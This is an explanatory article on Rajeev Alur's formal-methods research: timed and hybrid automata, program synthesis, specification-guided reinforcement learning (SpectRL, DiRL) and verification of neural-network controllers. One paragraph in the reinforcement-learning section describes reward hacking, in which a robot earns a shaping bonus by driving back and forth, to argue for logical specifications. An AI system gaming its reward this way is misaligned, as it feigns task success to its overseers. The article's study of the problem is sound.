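# Rajeev Alur, the Penn ASSET Center and formal methods for safe AI

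## Alur's background in formal verification

Rajeev Alur is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who works on formal methods, which are mathematical languages and algorithms for stating what a computer system must do and proving that it does so. Since 2022 he has also been the founding director of ASSET, Penn Engineering's center for safe, explainable and trustworthy AI-enabled systems. Much of his earlier work bears on the controllers inside cars, medical devices and aircraft, where an error can kill. Engineers now put machine learning into the same kinds of machine, and anyone who wants to trust such a machine still has to state what it must never do and find grounds for believing that it won't.

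According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Rajeev Alur's Biography*, Alur earned a bachelor's degree at IIT Kanpur in 1987 and a doctorate at Stanford in 1991, then worked at Bell Labs before joining Penn in 1997. His textbook *Principles of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) covers software that senses and controls a physical process, such as a pacemaker or a car. In 2024 he won the Knuth Prize for contributions to the foundations of computer science. In 2025 the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) gave him its annual award, crediting him with helping to establish cyber-physical systems as an academic discipline.

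Alur was general chair of the Federated Logic Conference (FLoC), which drew about 2,100 people to Lisbon in July 2026. Vardi (2026) circulated Alur's account of the event in *A message regarding FLoC and SIGLOG*. Alur highlighted the interaction between logic and AI, writing that generative AI is making formal verification viable at large scale and that formal methods are making AI-enabled systems more trustworthy.

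### Specifications and model checking

A specification is a precise statement, usually a logical formula, that every run of a system either satisfies or violates. A run is the sequence of states the system passes through, and for a controller or a network protocol it has no natural end. Temporal logic expresses statements about order in time, and two of its main operators are "always" and "eventually". "Always p" holds for a run if p is true at every moment, and "eventually p" holds if p is true now or at some later moment.

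The operators are more useful in combination. "Always, if a request arrives, then eventually a reply follows" rules out any run in which a request is never answered. The order of the operators matters. A lamp that blinks forever satisfies "always eventually on", because it will always flash again, but it violates "eventually always on".

Model checking is an algorithmic search through all behaviors of a system model for one that violates a specification. If the search finds one, the engineer gets that run as a counterexample. If it finishes without finding one, the property holds for the model. Checking a plain "always" property is a reachability problem. As Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues (1995) explain in *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems*, a condition always holds exactly when the system cannot get from an initial state to a state that violates it. An "eventually" property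 needs a different search, because no finite part of a run can refute it. In a finite model, the algorithm looks for a loop that the system can enter and repeat forever without the condition ever becoming true.

A completed search yields a worst-case guarantee, a proof that the property holds for every behavior the model allows, however unlikely. A statistical guarantee is a bound on how often a property fails, valid under stated assumptions about the data. If a controller passes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure, then with 95 percent confidence its failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, provided that future runs come from the same distribution as the tests. The bound depends heavily on that assumption, and even when the assumption holds, rare disasters remain possible. Worst-case proofs have a different weakness. They apply only to the model, so they don't cover a real train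 that accelerates harder than the modeled one.

Researchers in machine learning often settle for statistical guarantees, and the logic community has taken an interest in them. FoPSS, a summer school attached to FLoC 2026, offered a course on Seldonian algorithms, which produce learned models that meet fairness and safety requirements with a guaranteed probability.

### Timed automata

Classical model checking tracked the order of events but not how long they took. In *A theory of timed automata*, Alur and Dill (1994) argued that this was inadequate for control systems, such as those in airplanes and toasters, that depend on real time. They had presented a preliminary version in 1990. (The prize citation, SIGACT's *2024 Knuth Prize*, dates the two versions to 1991 and 1995, but the first page of the journal article gives the earlier years.) Their timed automaton is a finite state machine with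 real-valued clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can require a clock to satisfy a condition, such as "x is less than 5", and can reset clocks to zero.

Their worked example is a railroad crossing with a train, a gate and a controller, each with one clock.

- The train signals its approach more than 2 minutes before it enters the crossing, and it signals its exit less than 5 minutes after the approach signal.
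- The controller orders the gate down exactly 1 minute after the approach signal, and orders it up within 1 minute of the exit signal.
- The gate closes less than 1 minute after the order to close, and opens between 1 and 2 minutes after the order to open.

The safety requirement is that the gate is always closed while the train is inside. It holds because the gate closes less than 2 minutes after the approach signal, and the train arrives later than that. Alur and Dill also require that the gate never stay closed for more than 10 minutes at a stretch, and adding up the delays shows that it stays closed for less than 7. The safety requirement sets no time limit, but it fails if the clocks are removed from the model, because the train can then arrive before the gate closes.

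A person can add up the delays in a system this small, but an algorithm has to handle any such system. While the train approaches, its clock might read 1.3, 1.31 or 1.314, and each reading is a different state of the system. There are uncountably many states, so no search can list them all. Letting time advance in fixed ticks avoids this problem but limits accuracy, however short the tick. Alur and Dill describe an automaton that has runs in continuous time but none in fixed ticks, because the delay between one event and the next keeps shrinking forever.

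Their own solution relies on the fact that the automaton tests a clock only by comparing it with constants. Rescaling turns fractional constants into whole numbers. The automaton never compares the train's clock with anything above 5, so all readings above 5 are interchangeable. Readings of 3.2 and 3.7 are also interchangeable, because they pass the same tests and the next whole number both reach is 4. Whole numbers must be kept separate from the readings between them, since a reading of 2 fails the test "greater than 2" and a reading of 2.1 passes it. This gives 12 groups of interchangeable readings, called regions: the six whole numbers from 0 to 5, the five gaps between them, and everything above 5. In general, a single clock with largest constant c has 2c + 2 regions.

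With two clocks, the whole-number parts are no longer enough. If x reads 0.3 and y reads 0.7, then y reaches 1 first; swap the readings and x does. The order of the fractional parts therefore decides which tests will come true first, and Alur and Dill put two sets of readings in the same region only if

- every clock has the same whole-number part in both, or is past its largest constant in both;
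- the fractional parts of the clocks not yet past their constants come in the same order;
- the same ones among these clocks stand exactly on a whole number.

Two clocks with largest constants 2 and 1 give 28 regions. For k clocks with largest constants c₁ to cₖ, the number of regions is finite and at most k! × 2ᵏ × (2c₁ + 2) × … × (2cₖ + 2). This bound is loose, giving 192 for the two-clock case. The three clocks of the railroad crossing have largest constants 5, 2 and 1, so the bound is 6 × 8 × 12 × 6 × 4 = 13,824.

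The algorithm then pairs each state of the machine with each region and draws an edge wherever some amount of waiting followed by a transition leads from one pair to another. The result is an ordinary finite graph that the usual search can handle. The search has to discard paths on which infinitely many events happen in a finite time, since no physical system can do that.

The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of clocks, and Alur and Dill prove the problem PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Part of the growth in running time comes from the number of joint states, which is exponential in the number of components even without clocks. The method works when the specification is deterministic. If the specification is a timed automaton that may choose between several transitions on the same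 event, no algorithm can decide in general whether a system meets it.

Regions have been widely used despite these limits. SIGLOG's *The 2016 Alonzo Church Award for Outstanding Contributions to Logic and Computation* (2016), which honored Alur and Dill for this work, says regions played a part in virtually every later decidability result for real-time and hybrid systems. Industrial tools use coarser groupings derived from regions.

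### Hybrid automata

The clocks in a timed automaton always advance at rate 1, but quantities such as temperature and speed can change at varying rates. *Hybrid Automata*, by Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, generalized the timed automaton to a machine in which quantities change continuously within each state, following differential equations.

The standard example is a thermostat, and *The theory of hybrid automata* gives numbers for one. The thermostat has two states, Off and On. In Off, the temperature x falls at the rate 0.1x. In On, it changes at the rate 5 − 0.1x, so it climbs toward 50 degrees if the heater stays on. The room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. The heater may come on once x is below 19 and must come on by the time x reaches 18. Solving the equation for Off shows that the heater comes on between 0.51 and 1.05 time units after the start. The model doesn't specify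 the exact moment, so a proof about it has to cover every moment in that window.

Reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, which means no algorithm can correctly determine, for every automaton and every pair of states, whether the system can get from one state to the other. The 1995 analysis by Alur and colleagues shows that this is true even when the only variables are clocks that run at rate 1 or rate 2, if the automaton can test whether two clocks are equal. A clock reading of 1/2ⁿ can represent the number n, and the faster clocks can be used to halve the reading, which adds one to n, or double it, which subtracts one. Two such counters and a finite program can simulate any computer, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do. Reachability becomes decidable if the automaton compares clocks only with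 constants, because rescaling the clocks then turns the system into a timed automaton. But even with that restriction, it is undecidable if a clock can stop and restart.

Verification of hybrid systems therefore came to rely on methods that often work but are not guaranteed to. Alur and colleagues consider only quantities that change at constant rates within each state, which excludes the thermostat. Their procedure represents the reachable states as a union of polyhedra and adds to it step by step until no new states appear, which may never happen. To make the procedure stop, they replace the exact set with a larger, simpler one. If the larger set contains no bad state, the system is safe. If it contains one, the result is inconclusive, because the simplification may have introduced the bad state.

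One of their examples is a water tank. The level rises 1 inch per second with the pump on and falls 2 inches per second with it off. A monitor signals the pump to turn off at 10 inches and on at 5, and each switch takes effect 2 seconds after the signal. The analysis took 0.4 seconds to show that the level stays between 1 and 12 inches.

### Program synthesis and ExCAPE

Verification checks an existing program, while in program synthesis a computer searches for a program that meets a given specification. *Syntax-guided synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) made this search practical by having the user supply both a logical formula and a grammar that limits the candidate expressions. *Search-based Program Synthesis* (Alur, Singh, Fisman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the usual method with a program that returns the maximum of two numbers, x and y. A learner proposes a candidate,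 such as "x". A verifier checks it against the formula for all inputs and returns a counterexample, x = 0 and y = 1, which later candidates must also satisfy. After three more failures ("y", "1" and "x + y"), the learner produces "if x ≤ y then y else x", which passes.

The learner can use any heuristic because the verifier rejects any wrong guess. The solver that won the general track of the 2017 competition built its conditionals with decision-tree learning, a standard machine-learning technique. In the first competition, in 2014, no solver could synthesize a function that returns the maximum of four numbers. By 2017, solvers could do this for 21 numbers.

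Much of this work took place within ExCAPE, a five-year, $10 million National Science Foundation project that Alur led from 2012. In Penn Today's announcement of the project, Alur gave the example of a robotic car that has to park. The programmer would supply the goal, the rough sequence of maneuvers and a rule against collisions, and the computer would work out when to start turning and by how much.

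Learning was still a way to find programs that logic could check, but Alur's later work also addresses systems in which the learned part stays in the finished product. When he received the Knuth Prize in September 2024, Alur said that AI was becoming a key component of the next generation of computer systems (Pappas, 2024, *Rajeev Alur Receives the 2024 Donald E. Knuth Prize*). He said this brought "new challenges to ensure that society can trust such systems" and that those challenges would motivate his research from then on.

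## Training agents from logical specifications

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error, usually to maximize a numerical reward that an engineer writes by hand. Alur co-wrote a tutorial on the subject, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), with support from a National Science Foundation safety program. The tutorial argues that hand-written rewards mix up the problem of stating what the agent should do with the problem of giving it feedback that helps it learn.

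Suppose an engineer gives a warehouse robot 10 points for each delivery and subtracts 20 for each collision. A shortcut with a 5 percent risk of collision then lowers the robot's average score by one point, so the robot will learn to use it whenever the time saved is worth more than a point, even though nobody decided that this risk was acceptable. The engineer may also add a small bonus for each meter the robot moves toward its destination, because a robot that earns nothing until its first delivery may never make one. If there is no penalty for moving away, the robot can collect the bonus forever by driving back and forth, which RL researchers call reward hacking.

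The alternative is to write the task as a specification, here "eventually reach the target, and always stay clear of obstacles", and let an algorithm set the rewards. In the tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues add that ordinary rewards can't capture some tasks. An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action, but if a robot must go to a shelf and come back, the right direction depends on whether it has already been to the shelf. This argument is weaker than the first, because engineers can use a reward machine, a reward function with a small memory.

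### Reward and probability of success

RL researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, which has three parts: a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for each possible next state. The agent doesn't know these probabilities and has to sample from them by acting, often in a simulator. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers usually want the policy with the highest discounted reward, which is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. In specification-guided RL, they want the policy most likely to produce a run that satisfies the specification.

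These two aims can conflict, and the tutorial gives a four-state example. From the start state, a risky action leads to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5. A patient action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability ε at each step. The agent can't leave the goal or the dead end. If the specification is "eventually reach the goal", the risky policy satisfies it with probability 0.5 and the patient policy with probability 1.

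Now let the reward be 1 for every step the agent spends at the goal. The expected discounted rewards are

- γ / (2(1 − γ)) for the risky policy;
- εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)) for the patient policy.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the risky policy earns 4.5 and the patient one about 0.74. The patient policy waits 100 steps on average, and discounting reduces a reward of 1 received after 100 steps to about 0.00003. An algorithm that maximizes this reward will therefore learn the risky policy, which fails half the time.

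A higher discount factor fixes this case, because the patient policy earns more once γ exceeds 1/(1 + ε), which is about 0.990. But if ε were 0.001, γ would have to exceed 0.999, and the engineer doesn't know ε in advance.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that the problem goes beyond one bad reward. For "eventually", no discounted reward works in every case if the engineer has to fix it before knowing the transition probabilities. Their proof compares two versions of an environment much like the one above. In the first, the direct action always reaches the goal and the waiting state never leads there, so any correct reward must favor the direct action by some margin. In the second, the probabilities are slightly different, so that the direct action very occasionally fails and the waiting state does lead to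 the goal, after an enormous delay. Waiting is now the better policy because it always reaches the goal. With a long enough delay, though, discounting makes the change in reward too small to overcome the margin, and the direct action still earns more. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the agent's whole history.

The theorem does not rule out every approach. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed rewards and discounts that let an agent learn to maximize the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula. But the discount factor must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown probabilities. Another option is to average the reward over an infinite run instead of discounting it. Alur and colleagues show that this works for a plain "eventually" or "always",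 but it loses the sample-size guarantees that make discounted rewards attractive.

### Why unlimited time rules out a guarantee

An RL algorithm is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if an engineer can choose an error tolerance and a failure probability δ, and then know how many samples the algorithm needs to learn a policy that is within the tolerance of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. That number may depend on the size of the environment and of the formula, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

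No fixed number of samples can guarantee that an agent learns a good policy for an "eventually" with no time limit. Yang, Littman and Carbin, who were not at Penn, proved this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), at about the same time as Alur's group. In their example, an agent has two actions. At each attempt, one leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which is which. Repeating the right action reaches the goal with probability 1. But if p is one in 100 million and the agent makes a million attempts, there is a 99 percent chance that it has seen nothing happen and can only guess. More samples don't solve the problem, because for any fixed number, p could be so small that the agent would probably still see nothing happen.

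The tutorial's sketch of the proof assumes δ > 0.9, which looks like a slip for 1 − δ > 0.9. Under the tutorial's definition, δ > 0.9 means the required probability of success is below 0.1, and guessing between two actions does better than that. In their 2021 proof, Alur and colleagues set the failure probability at 0.1 and the tolerance below one half. Their proof is for "always stay safe", and they note that it can be modified for "eventually".

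The argument starts from two environments chosen so that no policy is good enough in both. In each, the dangerous transition is so rare that, with probability at least 0.9, the learner's samples look exactly as they would in a third environment where nothing ever goes wrong. In that third environment, a PAC algorithm would then have at least a 0.8 probability of producing mostly policies that suit the first environment, and at least a 0.8 probability of producing mostly policies that suit the second. This is a contradiction, because the two outcomes can't happen in the same run, yet their probabilities would add up to at least 1.6.

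A fixed time limit restores the guarantee. Suppose the agent with two actions must reach the goal within 1,000 steps. If p is one in 100 million, even the best policy succeeds only about once in 100,000 runs, so a wrong guess barely lowers the agent's chance of success. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, a number of samples fixed in advance is enough to detect it. Yang and colleagues prove that PAC learning is possible if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. A suitable reward is also easy to find in this case, since the agent can get 1 at the deadline if the run satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise.

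These results concern worst-case environments. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms for temporal logic do well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible. Extra knowledge also helps. For instance, if the engineer knows a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability, PAC algorithms exist even without a deadline.

A deadline makes the logic less expressive. Alur, Bastani and colleagues point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) that on a finite run, "always eventually on" and "eventually always on" both mean that a lamp is on at the last step, so the formulas no longer distinguish a blinking lamp from a steady one. Their paper studies a different remedy, discounting the logic itself. For some λ below 1, a run scores λⁿ on "eventually" if it first reaches the goal at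 step n, and 1 − λⁿ on "always" if it first breaks a rule at step n. The distant future then hardly matters, and a PAC algorithm exists. If every operator in the formula has the same λ, the formula also translates exactly into a reward machine, but if the values of λ differ, the best policy may need infinite memory.

But discounted logic changes the goal. In the four-state example with λ = 0.9, the risky policy scores 0.45 and the patient one about 0.07, so the policy that fails half the time again ranks higher. With λ = 0.99, a robot that avoids collisions for 500 steps and then hits someone scores 0.993 out of 1 on "always avoid collisions". Discounting makes sense when an early success is worth more than a late one, but it is a bad way to express a rule that the agent must never break.

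### From SpectRL to DiRL

For practical algorithms, Alur's group turned to tasks that an agent can complete in finite time. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2019), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, introduced a language called SpectRL with four constructs:

- "achieve b" means reach a state in which b is true;
- "φ ensuring b" means carry out task φ while b stays true at every step;
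- "φ₁; φ₂" means carry out φ₁ and then φ₂;
- "φ₁ or φ₂" means carry out either one.

Here b is a predicate, a function that returns true or false for any given state. For example, a drone must photograph a site q and return to its owner at p without hitting building O or running out of fuel. Its specification is "achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)".

The first SpectRL tool compiled such a specification into a single reward function. It added a small automaton to track which subtasks the agent had finished and gave partial credit for getting closer to the next one. The learned policies succeeded at least 97 percent of the time on every task in the paper's own benchmark.

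Tasks that involve a choice turned out to be harder. In the tutorial's warehouse, a robot starts in region A and must visit corner C1 or C2 and then reach region B, avoiding obstacles throughout. There is no direct route from C2 to B. A reward that gives equal credit for either corner leads the robot to whichever is easier to reach, and if that is C2, it gets stuck. In an earlier overview with the same title as the tutorial, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Bansal attributes this to the greedy nature of RL algorithms.

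DiRL, which Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) presented in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, deals with the problem by planning over the structure of the formula:

1. It turns the specification into a graph. Each vertex is a region (A, C1, C2 and B in the warehouse) and each edge is a subtask, such as reaching C1 from A without touching an obstacle. Every path from A to B is a way of satisfying the specification.
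2. It picks the unprocessed region that is nearest to the start, beginning with A itself, and runs the policies learned so far to find out in which states the robot arrives there.
3. From those states, it trains a separate neural network for each outgoing edge.
4. It estimates each network's probability of success, P, by sampling, and sets the cost of the edge to −log P.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the nearest unprocessed region is the final one, then chains together the networks along the best path.

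This is Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, except that DiRL has to discover the length of each edge by training. The logarithm is there because the probabilities along a path multiply while Dijkstra's algorithm adds, so the path with the lowest total cost is the one with the highest product. With invented probabilities, the warehouse might look like this:

| Edge | Probability of success (invented) | Cost |
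|---|---|---|
| A to C1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| A to C2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C1 to B | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| C2 to B | 0.05 | 3.00 |

DiRL first trains the two edges that leave A. C2 is nearer, so DiRL trains the edge from C2 to B next, which gives a route with a total cost of 3.05. C1 is now the nearest unprocessed region, so DiRL trains the edge from C1 to B. This gives a route with a total cost of 0.33, and the search ends. The robot goes through C1 and succeeds with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, compared with less than 0.05 through C2. If the edge from A to C2 had worked only 60 percent of the time, at a cost of 0.51, DiRL would have finished without training the edge from C2 to B.

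The 2021 paper proves that the chained policy satisfies the specification with probability at least equal to this product. DiRL estimates the edge probabilities from samples, so in practice the guarantee is only statistical. A worst-case guarantee would require verifying the networks.

DiRL also doesn't guarantee an optimal plan. It uses one path for all runs, although the best path may differ between two states in the same region. Dijkstra's algorithm assumes that edge weights are fixed, but here the weight of an edge leaving a region depends on how the robot entered it. The lowest-weight route into C1 might leave the robot facing a wall. In the 2021 paper, Jothimurugan and colleagues concede that their search order is a heuristic and list the single path as a limitation that later versions could address. They also assume that training can restart from any state the agent has already visited,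 which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a real robot.

### Experiments and later work

The 2021 experiments compared DiRL with five other methods on simulated tasks: the original SpectRL tool, a method based on another temporal logic (TLTL), two that used reward machines (QRM and HRM) and a hierarchical planner (R-AVI). In a building with 16 rooms, the robot faced five specifications of increasing length, each made up of choices like the one between C1 and C2. DiRL learned good policies for all five, while none of the other methods got beyond the second. The number of training steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. The tutorial's plots for the same kind of task extend to about 4 million samples for a single leg and 17.5 million for four.

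DiRL also beat the baselines at controlling a robot arm that had to grip a block, lift it and carry it to a target. According to the tutorial, DiRL needed fewer than 400,000 samples for pick-and-place tasks. In a nine-room building, most of the methods did reasonably well on the easier specifications. DiRL's advantage appeared when the easier first step led to a dead end or when the task was long. DiRL's developers ran these comparisons themselves and had to write the reward machines for QRM and HRM by hand.

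*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026) describes several systems from other groups that build on this work. CLAPS (2023) learns neural policies for SpectRL tasks, with formal guarantees that they satisfy the specification. DeepLTL (2025) can follow formulas it wasn't trained on, including formulas about infinite runs, which SpectRL can't express.

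Their own system, AutoSpec, addresses a weakness in DiRL, which can struggle when a specification is logically correct but too coarse to learn from. AutoSpec uses successful and failed runs to adjust the specification, and can trim a region, add a waypoint or open an alternative route. In one of their tests, the goal region included a blocked room from which the robot could not escape, and the policy succeeded 15 percent of the time. After AutoSpec removed that room from the goal region, success rose to 85 percent. In randomly generated 100-room environments, DiRL succeeded about 20 percent of the time alone and about 60 percent with AutoSpec, while average computing time rose from 240 to 390 seconds.

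That is a large improvement on DiRL, but the robot still fails four times in ten in a simulated grid. AutoSpec also needs the underlying learner to produce some successful runs. When Ambadkar and colleagues paired it with LSTS, a 2024 algorithm that spreads exploration over all edges at once, LSTS never succeeded on several edges, so AutoSpec could not help with them.

### When the specification is wrong

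AutoSpec only narrows a specification, so every run that satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. This helps when the specification is right but too vague, not when it asks for the wrong thing. A formula can be wrong, just as a reward can. The tutorial's formula for the warehouse robot is "eventually at the target, and always clear of obstacles". The robot's job is to transport boxes, but the formula doesn't mention boxes, so a robot that arrives without one satisfies it.

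A more careful engineer would add the box. The objective also has a problem, because a run either satisfies the specification or violates it, and all violations count the same. A robot that stops safely short of the target scores zero, and so does one that drives into a person. Once the robot can no longer make its deadline, nothing in the objective discourages it from hitting things. A reward can at least penalize the collision more heavily, although the engineer then has to choose the numbers again.

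In their 2021 paper on transforming specifications, Alur and colleagues argue that requirements such as "visit these targets in this order and avoid obstacles" are more natural to write in logic than in numbers, and that engineers can check the finished policy against the formula independently of how the agent learned it. This independent check matters for safety because a high score on a shaped reward may only mean that the agent has found a way to collect the bonuses. The training rewards can be crude if engineers test the final policy against the specification instead. SpectRL and DiRL still use shaped rewards internally, and users have to supply a measure of how close the agent is to making each predicate true.

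Every SpectRL specification depends on functions that return true or false for a given state, and the 2021 DiRL paper describes this as a common assumption that is necessary for interpreting a specification. The predicates in its robot-arm experiments include "the gripper is near the block" and "the block is above the table", which a program can compute from a few coordinates. Ambadkar and colleagues, working independently of Penn, note that users often define such functions correctly but too coarsely to guide learning, and they conclude that good specifications remain hard to design in practice. Nobody has written a true-or-false function for an instruction such as "drive considerately", and neither SpectRL nor DiRL can use the instruction until someone does.

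## Verifying and structuring systems that contain neural networks

DiRL outputs neural networks, and a good success rate in simulation is weak evidence that they will work from an untested starting position. Alur and his co-authors have therefore developed methods for proving properties of trained systems. They have also designed systems in which a network does only part of the job and ordinary code does the rest, so there is less to prove.

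### Verisig

Each neuron in a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, x, and applies a fixed curve to it. For a sigmoid neuron the curve is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, a group that included Alur, noticed that this curve solves a simple differential equation. A whole network can therefore become a hybrid automaton, which existing tools could already analyze. The method has five steps:

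1. Replace each neuron's sigmoid with a variable g that starts at 0.5 and changes at the rate x·g(1 − g). After exactly one unit of time, g equals σ(x). If x is 2, for instance, g climbs from 0.5 to 0.88.
2. Give each layer its own state in the automaton, in which all the neurons of that layer evolve together for one time unit.
3. On the transition to the next layer, compute the new weighted sums from the values just reached, then reset every g to 0.5 and the clock to 0.
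4. Connect this automaton to a model of the physical system, so that the network's output steers the system and the system's new state becomes the network's next input.
5. Run a reachability tool, Flow*, on the combination.

The translation is exact, but in the last step Flow* overestimates the set of reachable states, so a failed proof is inconclusive.

The first test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car too weak to climb a hill must first drive up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Researchers normally call the task solved if a controller averages a reward of at least 90 over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that their controller, which had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, would earn at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They split the range into 13 pieces and proved the property for 12 of them, which took 8 to 24 minutes per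 piece and about three hours in all. The proof failed between −0.60 and −0.59, and they then found that a car starting at −0.60 earned only 88, a shortfall that an average over random starts could easily have hidden.

In the second test, a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons had to keep a simulated quadrotor within 32 centimeters of its planned path for 30 steps. Proving this for every starting position in a 10-centimeter square took about seven and a half hours. Ivanov and colleagues also timed Verisig on larger networks, with up to ten layers and 128 neurons per layer. Verisig's running time grew in proportion to the number of layers, while a rival method's grew exponentially. This comparison covered the networks alone, without a car or a quadrotor.

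### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

Controllers in this field are still small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition between tools that verify neural networks controlling physical systems. Verisig took part in an earlier year. Four tools were tested on 12 benchmarks, the same ones as in 2025. In one, a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. Another uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, to keep two aircraft apart.

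Verification tools can handle larger networks if they analyze a network without the physical system. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest where a typical task is to check whether any small change to an image can change its classification. The benchmarks include the image classifier VGG16 and a vision transformer. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds for each neuron and passes them through the network on a graphics processor. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into cases. The contest attracted 13 tools, compared with 8 teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an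 open problem.

A finished proof may not hold for the deployed network. Many tools reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, so an input close to the boundary can be proved safe but be unsafe in practice. Under the contest's older rules, a proof and a counterexample for the same property could in principle both count as correct. The organizers tightened the rules in 2026 to prevent this.

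Language models are even harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model must, in the worst case, try every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token inputs. Verification becomes feasible only when the permitted inputs have a compact description, such as a logical constraint.

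### Camera-based perception

Verisig verifies controllers that read a few numbers, such as position and speed. Cameras pose a different problem because nobody has equations for computing an airplane's camera image from its position. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measure how often the perception network is wrong and verify the rest of the system using those error rates, without analyzing the network itself.

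Watson and colleagues' main example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network from an experimental Boeing system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centerline. The researchers divide distance into five bands and heading into three, which gives 15 states, and add an error state for a plane more than 8 meters or 35 degrees off. For each true state, they count how often TaxiNet outputs each state on labeled images. They combine these frequencies with the controller and the plane's motion to form a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next state.

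They build one chain for bright images and another for dark ones, because TaxiNet gets the heading right 91 percent of the time in bright light and only 54 percent in the dark. A scenario is 20 time steps under one kind of light. This table shows the highest probability of reaching the error state over two scenarios, for any start in which the plane is at least 90 percent likely to be on the centerline and pointing straight:

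| Light | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

Pooling the images, as earlier work did, would make the system look ten times worse than it is in daylight and much better than it is in the dark.

An engineer rarely knows in advance how the light will change, so Watson and colleagues prove a rule that covers scenarios in any order. In their example, a system has two normal states, and one scenario leads to an error with probability 0.2 from the first state and 0.1 from the second. If neither state has a probability above 0.7 at the start, the probability of error is at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. (The paper gives 0.15, which looks like an arithmetic slip.) Among runs without an error, neither state has a probability above 0.7 at the end, so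 the same bound applies to the next scenario, and the probability of an error in k scenarios is at most 1 − 0.83ᵏ. If several kinds of scenario preserve the same condition and each has an error probability of at most ε, the bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ holds for any sequence of k of them.

The rule is sound but often too weak to be useful. The taxiing example has an ε of 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark conditions, so the bound reaches 84 percent after five scenarios. The rule works best when errors are very rare. In a second example, a simulated race car never crashes in the model on any number of straight segments. Its worst-case probability of error is 6.9 percent over four right turns and 33.8 percent over four left turns, so an engineer might allow the car only on clockwise tracks.

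The proofs apply to the Markov chain, which treats measured frequencies as exact probabilities. Watson and colleagues also assume that TaxiNet's output depends only on the light and the current state, so the chain draws a new error at every step. Real errors can persist, since glare that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. Watson and colleagues advise taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt". The comparison between bright and dark conditions is more reliable than any single probability.

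### Alur's case for neurosymbolic systems

In recent talks, Alur argues for giving neural networks less to do by building neurosymbolic systems, which combine them with explicit programs or logical rules. *Online Talks by Rajeev Alur* lists a National Science Foundation lecture from June 2025, "Neurosymbolic Systems for Trustworthy AI". In the slides of an August talk, *Learning Symbols for Trustworthy AI* (2025), he claims that explicit symbols improve accuracy, reasoning, explanation and verification, and so give people better grounds for trust.

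The slides begin with the task of predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a hospital record. Alur wants "not just the answer, but also why", which a doctor might not get by simply asking a language model. In the system he and collaborators were developing, a neural network forecasts six quantities that doctors already use, including platelet count, creatinine and blood pressure. An ordinary program then computes the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. A rise of two or more points, together with a suspected infection, meets the clinical definition of sepsis. A doctor who receives a warning can see that it depends on, say, a forecast rise in creatinine, and can disagree with that forecast.

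Engineers can audit the program or verify it with classical methods. But the forecasts come from a neural network, and if a forecast is wrong, the score will be wrong even when the program is correct.

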